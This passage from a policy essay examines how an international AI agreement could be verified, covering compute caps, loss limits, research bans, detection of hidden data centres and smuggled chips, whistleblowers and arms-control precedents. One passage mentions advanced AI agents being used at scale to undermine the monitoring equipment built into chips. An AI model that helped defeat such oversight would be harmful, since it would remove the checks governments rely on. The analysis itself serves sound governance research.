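Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, shows how tests become less useful as models improve. The model did so well on most of the automated tests of AI research ability that they could no longer rule out a dangerous level of that ability. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

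Better access may not settle the question. In autumn 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A rival state would presumably see less than METR did.

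A cautious company unsure whether its model has crossed the threshold can assume that it has and add safeguards. A government bound by an agreement would have an incentive to assume the opposite, because admitting a crossing means admitting a violation. Its rival would give it no benefit of the doubt. The date of the crossing would also be uncertain, since users often find ways to get more out of a model months after training ends.

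### A draft agreement built on computing power

Negotiators could avoid some of these arguments by instead limiting the inputs used to build a model. The most detailed text of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would form its executive council. A technical body under them would run the system.

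The draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so Scher and colleagues add a presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the draft's technical limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Disputes would then be about whether a developer exceeded numerical limits, rather than about the developer's purpose or the model's ability.

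The numbers refer to training compute, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. This covers the many powerful models that predate the agreement, whose files are often already on the internet.
- Developers must report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, hand over the code and give inspectors access to the data. They may start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only training methods on an approved list.
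- Smaller runs need no permission.

Owners would also have to move any group of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. That is the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴, so the two limits support each other.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities. They chose compute as a measurable proxy for danger because nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Compute can be estimated in advance from the chips and the training time. It also has an exact definition, and the developer's records can show when a run passes 10²⁴.

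Researchers disagree widely about the right cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this one with the caps in three other proposals from 2025: a global "pause button" proposed by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how many H100s it would take to reach each cap in 100 days at full speed. Real training runs are less efficient and need perhaps two or three times as many.

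| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Monitoring or licence above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | about 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none given | about 1,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 120,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 120,000 |

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Scher and colleagues accept this because they would rather forbid harmless models than permit a fatal one. A cap of 10²⁷ would restrict far less of the industry, and violating it would require a huge data centre. But it is safe only if no model in the thousandfold range between the two caps is dangerous. The stricter cap covers that range, but violating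 it takes much less hardware. Monitors would have to find a hundred or so H100s, which fit into a shipping container.

### Why compute limits age

A fixed compute cap permits more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued after an agreement took effect, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would weaken as follows.

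| Years after the start | FLOP needed to match a 10²⁴ model from the start | What a 10²⁴ run would be worth at the start's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 7 × 10²⁶ |

A little after the fourth year, developers could build, without reporting it, a model that once required 10²⁴ FLOP. At the start, sixteen unmonitored H100s would have needed two years to train that model. They could train an equally capable one in 81 days after two years of progress, and in about nine days after four.

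At this rate, about 2.1 years of progress offsets each tenfold reduction in the cap, so a developer under the 10²⁴ cap could build in about six years what a 10²⁷ cap would permit immediately. But progress is not steady. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute required by a factor of about 7, equal to almost two years of average progress. Another discovery of that kind could use up most of a tenfold margin with little warning.

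Developers can also get more from a model after training it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and a developer can let them work longer or run many copies at once. A cap on training doesn't count the computation used to answer questions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities improved faster from around the time that companies began to rely on such methods and on more reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. One of its four measures showed no speed-up. That measure used a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not focused their training on that kind of task. The size of the gain therefore depends on the task, so it is hard for negotiators to account for it by adjusting a single number.

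Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning toward their limits because their definition of training includes it. They want an agreement to take effect before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, because controlling how people use finished models would require much more intrusive monitoring.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, has sped up as well. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the loss of the company's main models since 2022 (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models,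 all tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February onwards, roughly seven times as fast.

The implications for a compute cap depend on the cause, which the loss figures alone don't reveal. Larger training runs would have broken the cap, but better algorithms would not have. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity within a few months. This would still be a problem for a cap, because a state that respected one for two years while its researchers kept improving their methods could build up the same kind of backlog and use it all at once.

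The acceleration may also be smaller than it looks. Two broad indexes of model capability don't show the break, and METR researchers hypothesise that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

Pachocki published the data partly to propose loss as a shared safety measure. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A loss limit would go out of date more slowly than a compute cap in one respect, because loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. Developers can also measure loss before the later stages of training turn the model into a useful assistant.

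Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the argument that a loss limit would give the companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture and which brings its own safety problems. They could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods. A loss limit can also miss large differences in capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

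Comparing two countries would be harder still. Loss depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into pieces, so two laboratories can get different figures for equally good models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that supports publishing the data, raises this problem and suggests first comparing models within one family. That helps track one company's progress, but an agreement between the United States and China would need a number that means the same in both countries. They would have to agree on a test text and keep it secret from the developers, who could otherwise train on it. A cheater could also withhold its best model from testing.

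### Limits on research itself

If better algorithms weaken every limit on compute, one answer is to restrict research into them. Scher and colleagues reluctantly propose this. Their draft agreement would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, but would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They worry about steady gains and occasional leaps in algorithms, and also that someone will find a way to build AI that needs few specialised chips, which a compute cap would not protect against.

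Some argue that a research ban is enforceable because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Governments could interview them, watch where they work and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research.

The line would be difficult to draw. A researcher who makes a medical model cheaper to train may have found a way to make every model cheaper to train. Many ideas start as small experiments that use too little computing to be reported. As AI agents take over more of the work, a secret project needs fewer people who might talk. This weakens the strongest argument for enforceability, which relied on the pool of experts.

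That shift could itself be the line. The parties might promise to keep humans in charge of AI research, the concern behind Burnham's warning about a tipping point. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

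These figures are more useful for following a trend than for defining a violation. If the parties agreed that AI may do no more than half of the research, they would still have to decide whether to count hours, lines of code or ideas. The AI Security Institute's letter compares the value of OpenAI's agent usage with the pay of its researchers. That ratio would fall if the price of computing fell, even if agents still did as much of the work. A laboratory could also keep people formally in charge while they approved whatever the agents proposed.

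### Safety margins and scheduled revision

No sharp line stays close to the danger permanently, so a workable agreement would probably combine several lines. Scher and colleagues use a sharp compute cap, a research ban to keep the cap effective for longer, and a general ban on superintelligence to cover whatever the other two miss. They also set the cap below the level at which they expect danger, and give the coalition's technical body a procedure for changing it.

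Arms control offers precedents for a low cap, set below what governments already have. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships, and under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to phase out thousands of warheads each.

A margin for AI deprives the parties of useful models. Under a cap of 10²⁴, a hospital group that needed a larger model for diagnosis would have to apply for an exemption, which either superpower could veto. The margin also makes a violation a weaker sign of danger. A state that trains a model slightly above a very low cap has broken its promise without endangering anyone. The others must then either punish it for something harmless or let it pass and so begin to move the line.

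A cap gets looser as it ages unless it is revised. In the draft, the head of the technical body can tighten a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. A government that benefits from the looser cap can therefore restore the old threshold by refusing to approve the change. The Montreal Protocol allows its members to tighten limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, but when two superpowers disagree, neither has a majority.

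The two sides could instead agree at the start that the cap will fall by a factor of three each year unless both vote to keep it. A government would then need its rival's consent to hold the cap steady while better algorithms weakened it. But the cap would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² in a little over four years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the threshold falls, because more actors become able to break the rules. They expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of enforcement to fail. If the research ban worked and algorithms stopped improving, the cuts would also take away useful models without improving safety.

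A moving cap also makes it more important to know when a violation took place. Suppose the cap falls from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP in January 2030, and a year later inspectors find an unreported model that took 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The finished file may be identical whether its developers trained it in 2029 or 2030. In 2029, they would have failed to report a run that could have been approved, but in 2030 they would have broken the agreement's central ban.

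## Finding AI projects that were never declared

A compute cap restrains only the chips that monitors know about. A government that wants to cheat can do its forbidden work in an undeclared project and hide the people and equipment from monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips big enough to break the agreement must be monitored. They divide the job into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that nobody has declared.

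They expect governments to manage the tasks that involve known chips, because each task has a crude fallback. Governments can cut the power to a monitored data centre if inspectors can't tell what it is computing, and they can halt chip production if officials lose track of new chips. Halting production is feasible because only a few companies can make these chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Secret chip factories might become possible once much simpler chips are enough to break the agreement, but a factory would still be larger and easier to spot than the data centre it supplied.

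Inspectors can't fall back on cutting the power to hidden chips, because they don't know which building the chips are in. Lowering the cap also makes finding hidden chips harder more than it does any other monitoring task, because a violation then takes fewer chips and monitors have to look for smaller facilities among more ordinary buildings. The number of chips matters less in a monitored facility, where every chip is already under observation.

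If governments track all new chips, a cheater has only the chips it hid before the agreement began. Those chips eventually wear out, but until then better algorithms let them do more every year.

### What gives a data centre away

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors can find most facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, the power used by 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. The main clue is the cooling equipment. That many chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water chillers, which normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building gives an analyst a reason to look more closely.

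The cooling equipment for a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. For one with 100, it looks like the air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Small data centres are also hard to pick out in electricity records. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, as do millions of other businesses.

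The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to identify data centres. The program recognised every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are weak evidence for where detection stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may have capabilities that don't appear in public research.

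A determined cheater would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000. They also say they have not studied concealment in depth. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, legal obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

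### Counting chips instead of buildings

An alternative is to track the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this partly because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. To avoid detection, a government might split 100,000 H100s into twenty clusters of 5,000, each drawing about 6 megawatts, as much power as 5,500 American homes. A government set on cheating would probably accept a 30 percent higher cost.

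Splitting a project also gives monitors more sites to find. Suppose monitors have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a single large site. If the project is split into twenty small sites and the chances of finding each are independent, monitors are as likely to find at least one when each has about a 0.5 percent chance of being found. Splitting therefore helps the cheater only if each small site is at least twenty times harder to find than the large one, and if finding one doesn't lead monitors to the rest.

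Scher and Thiergart add that most data centres have little to do with AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of the industry's power use when they wrote. Inspecting them all would waste effort and would take inspectors into sensitive sites, such as those that run a government's classified networks. But fewer than twenty factories make AI chips, so sales records can show where most of the chips went.

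Koopmanschap and Barten tested how well public information can account for the world's AI chips. Researchers at Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that owned them. Concentrated ownership makes tracing easier. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

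Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to work out who owns AI chips, but it doesn't track where the chips are or who is using them. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers sites that hold only 15 percent of the chips. A monitoring body with the right to demand invoices and delivery addresses should do much better, though its records would still depend on the honesty of the companies and governments supplying them.

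Chip smuggling into China offers a partial test, because the United States has been trying to keep advanced chips out of the country since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total. The chip ownership figures for China exclude smuggled chips.

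Public allegations of chip smuggling account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI guessed what share of smuggling comes to light, using a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells, was somewhat higher than the one based on allegations.

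This case differs from an agreement because selling these chips is legal inside China, whereas a government that had signed an agreement would at least have to appear to help find them. But the case shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can go missing from official channels while a powerful government is looking for them.

Chip accounting can also date past conduct. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler exposes earlier shipments. In the largest case, American prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Under an agreement, records of such deliveries would show the earliest date a hidden cluster could have started work, but not what it computed or when.

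### Whether monitors can find a training run before it ends

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting for data. At an assumed 40 percent of full speed, ten thousand H100s together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
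|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

If monitors have a 10 percent chance of discovering the facility in any month, their chance of finding it within m months is 1 − 0.9ᵐ. They would catch a 290-day run before it ended about 63 percent of the time, a 29-day run about 10 percent of the time, and a three-day run about 1 percent of the time.

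In practice, the monthly chance of detection would depend on the facility's size. If monitors had only a 0.5 percent monthly chance of finding a cluster of 100 H100s, they would have about a 5 percent chance of catching it during the 290 days it needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cheater can exceed a low cap with either a small facility or a short run, but exceeding a high cap requires a long run at a conspicuous facility.

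Monitors get more time if they can also detect preparations for training. If a facility takes a year to build and monitors have a 10 percent chance of detecting it in each month of construction, they will find it before training starts about 72 percent of the time. They lose most of this advantage if the cheater finished building before the agreement took effect.

They can also keep looking after the run is over. If they had a 10 percent chance of finding the 10,000-chip facility each month, they would have about a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year of the start of training. But if the run took 29 days, most of those discoveries would come after it had ended, and by then the developers could have copied the model and moved it elsewhere. Electricity records might then show when the chips had been busy, but not whether they had been training a forbidden model.

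*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, describes a more optimistic calculation by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that proposes joint American and Chinese control of AI chips. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a rival using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

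If there are 20.2 million chips, 1.5 percent is about 300,000. If these are as fast as H100s and a cheater can use them together, they could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁷ in about three months. So the countries might not be able to enforce a compute cap even if the group's estimate is right. The estimate concerns a decisive lead. Under the plan, both countries keep raising the permitted level of AI in monitored data centres, so a cheater has to overtake rivals that are still advancing. Alexander also warns that such a deal would become impossible to police once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model.

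### Research that fits on eight chips

Scher and colleagues want a ban on AI research in addition to a compute cap. The ban would be harder to verify than the cap because research often needs few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, identified 36 improvements to pretraining methods used in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original paper gave enough information, Barnett estimated how much compute was used in the experiments that introduced each improvement. About half needed the capacity of fewer than 8 H100s.

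The transformer's inventors trained it on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could repeat all the training reported in their paper in a little over a day. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so its chip rules would not expose an experiment of this size.

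The count probably understates how much computing the inventors used, because papers seldom report failed experiments. It also covers only pretraining and only models whose developers published their methods. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully.

The computing used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would use around 1,000 H100s, which would be easier to detect. But some of that growth may have happened only because researchers had more chips, in which case a secret team could need fewer chips than the trend suggests.

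Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A secret laboratory with eight chips could find promising methods, but it would have to test them on a bigger cluster to learn which ones work on large models, and monitors are more likely to notice a bigger cluster.

Scher, also the lead author of the draft agreement, lists 28 measures that could help enforce a research ban. Twelve apply to declared organisations that could easily do forbidden research, such as today's AI companies, and five check what declared chips are doing, so 17 of the 28 work only on organisations or chips that monitors already know about. Another three are meant to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. The remaining eight are aimed at secret projects, and include whistleblower schemes, search warrants and sting operations.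 Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find such projects.

### What people and records can reveal

The methods differ in what they can uncover and in how well they can establish when it happened.

| Method | What it can reveal | Can it date a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | A secret project's existence, purpose and staff, or a false declaration | Roughly from memory, and more precisely if they bring documents |
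| Interviews | Contradictions between colleagues' accounts | Sometimes, if separate accounts agree |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases, hiring and conversations | Often, because messages and payments carry dates |
| Searches of suspected sites | Notes, code and experiment records | Often, if the records have survived |
| Auditors and record-keeping | Forbidden work inside a declared organisation | Yes, if the work passed through the monitored systems |
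| Reviews of code and models | New methods or unexplained gains in ability | They give only a latest possible date |

Whistleblowers are useful because large AI projects involve many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The contributor lists probably omit others who might notice a violation, such as people who build and maintain data centres.

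Suppose each of 300 participants independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 95 percent. With 30 participants, it is 26 percent. Real participants are not independent, since a government running a secret project would choose loyal people and watch them closely, but the figures show why team size matters so much.

Governments can make insiders more likely to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers from authoritarian states and to their families. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of what their employer has declared to monitors, and having monitors meet employees regularly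 in person. An engineer could then report a false declaration without knowing of any secret site.

A whistleblower may not know when a project started. Someone who joined in 2029, for example, can say that it was running by then, but not necessarily whether it began before the agreement took effect.

Interviews can help fill such gaps. Scher would have inspectors ask researchers whether they did forbidden work after the restrictions began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. But colleagues can rehearse a false story, and honest people misremember dates, so a contradiction may be a false alarm. Polygraph tests would not settle whether someone is lying, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, even though the CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take them.

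Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared projects without the suspected state's cooperation by intercepting messages, recruiting insiders and tracking spending on chips or researchers. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Spies have less to find in a secret AI laboratory than in a nuclear programme, because the laboratory's only conspicuous equipment is its chips and data centres. An agency may also have a message that dates a violation but be unable to show it to anyone without exposing its source, so the accuser could not prove to other governments when the violation happened.

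If intelligence identifies a particular building, inspectors can search it for the notes and experiment records that researchers usually keep because they need them for their own work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the target has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one, so it is hard to know how well these inspections would work in a dispute between major powers.

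The most precise dates would come from inside declared organisations. Scher suggests stationing auditors there permanently, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could also keep a signed record of every code change, which would show when a forbidden method first appeared. A company that wanted to cheat would keep the work out of that record, and the auditors might then notice only indirect signs, such as a senior researcher who seems to produce nothing.

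Scher also proposes checking the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unpublished methods. A secret laboratory might invent a method on a few hidden chips and then need a large, monitored cluster to use it. The review could stop that run, but it would prove only that someone had invented the method by that day, not who or when, and the inventor could claim to have done so before the ban. An unexplained jump in a model's test results is even weaker evidence, because a model's abilities are hard to predict.

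### When AI does the research

If AI agents let 30 people do the work of 300, the yearly chance of a report in the earlier example falls from 95 percent to 26 percent. If the agents also let the team finish in three months instead of a year, the chance of a report before it finishes is about 7 percent.

Baker and colleagues expect that secret projects would still need people to lead them and to build and maintain data centres. They also suggest requiring developers to train engineering AIs to refuse forbidden work and report it. A government could remove that training or leave it out, but the people who did so would know about the violation and might report it.

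Automating research with AI agents could make it easier to verify within monitored facilities. Software can scan what the agents read and write and log when they did it. Few people would object to this as strongly as to constant surveillance of human researchers. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so agents could work in a small hidden cluster. Scher thinks monitoring their output would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

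A secret project would also need a model good enough to do the research. Governments could try to stop such models from spreading, but Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-equipped state.

More capable AI could also undermine the monitoring equipment. The strongest attack that security planners usually consider involves about 1,000 skilled people working for years. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state with advanced AI might instead use 100,000 agents, each at least as skilled as a human expert. Monitors could use AI to improve their own defences, but governments can't quickly replace devices already built into millions of chips.

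Criminal penalties would also lose some of their effect. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. But a government that breaks its own promise does not fear prosecution in its own courts. Once AI can do the research, the government no longer has to persuade hundreds of scientists to take part, and monitors are left looking mainly for the chips.

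## Designing inspections that rivals will accept

If intelligence points to a hidden cluster of chips, inspectors have to enter the building, and the government that controls it has to let them in. While searching for a forbidden training run, they could also learn which spy agencies use the site, how its guards work and where a missile would do the most damage. Coe and Vaynman call this a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating without strengthening the inspecting side so much that it would rather attack or race than keep the deal.

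In their model, the two requirements can work against each other. In the earlier numerical example, an arms race leaves state A with 15 units of value, and a deal saves another 4 that A can use to reward state B for not building. If inspections teach A enough about B's defences to make a conflict worth 17 to A, A will no longer accept less than 17 under the deal, so only 2 units remain for the reward. B then has less to lose by cheating, so deterring it requires a higher probability of detection.

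| What a conflict is worth to A after inspecting B | Units left to reward B | Detection probability needed per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (inspectors learn nothing useful) | 4 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 17 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.72 |
| More than 18.25 | Less than 0.75 | No deal possible |

In the last row, the deal fails even if inspectors would notice every violation.

### Iraq and the war of 2003

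After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. It set up an inspection body, UNSCOM, to check the chemical and biological ones. American intelligence had not realised before the war how close Iraq was to building a nuclear weapon, so outsiders had little reason to rely on spies alone.

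For four years Iraq denied ever trying to make germ weapons. By early 1995, inspectors had found that it had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium that it couldn't account for, and in July Iraq admitted growing germs but denied putting them into weapons. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan after a family quarrel. Iraq then handed over crates of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins before the 1991 war. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery to the chance defection, although the inspectors' patient accounting for the growth medium seems to have helped too.

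The episode made Iraq's later denials hard to believe. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no forbidden weapons left, though it planned to start again once sanctions ended. But American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, with almost no direct evidence, that the programmes were still going. Analysts reasoned that a state so good at hiding things would leave little to find, so they did not take the lack of evidence as a sign that the programmes had stopped.

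Saddam had a reason to keep inspectors out even when he had no weapons to hide, because the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Organisation was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so an inspector who questioned its officers about weapons might learn how to get past his bodyguards. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

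Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might fear for his own safety. The United States invaded in March 2003, and an American-led team then searched the country and found no stockpiles. Many people have since assumed that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing a study by Gregory Koblentz that found ample evidence against it.

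They also believe that Iraq would have accepted thorough inspections, and so avoided the war, if inspections had not threatened the regime. This may go too far, because the invasion went ahead even after UN inspectors returned in November 2002, entered presidential sites and found no stockpiles. But those inspectors had less than four months to work, after twelve years of mistrust.

Monitors of an AI agreement could easily repeat the mistake. A government that turns inspectors away from a data centre may be hiding a forbidden model or protecting a code-breaking project that the agreement permits.

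### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and France might stop relying on that promise if it learned how low the stocks were. The United States similarly worried about what Japanese inspectors would learn about the defences of the Philippines.

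France would not limit air or land forces without inspections, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and conscription could enlarge an army quickly. The powers knew how to inspect such forces, since Allied officials had policed German disarmament in the 1920s, and even the French admitted that the inspections had worked. But the great powers never reached an agreement to open their own factories and depots to similar inspections, so air and land forces stayed unlimited.

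The same governments did agree to limit large warships, because they could check compliance without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could see it. A navy might slightly exceed its permitted tonnage unnoticed, but the Admiralty was confident that a large excess would be discovered.

Soviet and American negotiators faced the trade-off from the start of the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would expose more American secrets. The two sides avoided this trade-off in the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished their land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles travelled on trucks, often at night, so satellites could not keep count of them. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time.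 The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

From 1986 the Americans asked for much less. They would monitor one Soviet missile factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that they needed the sensor because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside but had different warheads. Soviet leaders had by then concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments signed the treaty knowing that the new system could miss some violations.

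AI monitors don't yet have a sensor like this. The missile inspectors measured physical quantities against objective standards, but researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about a model's dangers that all experts would accept.

### How many inspections are enough

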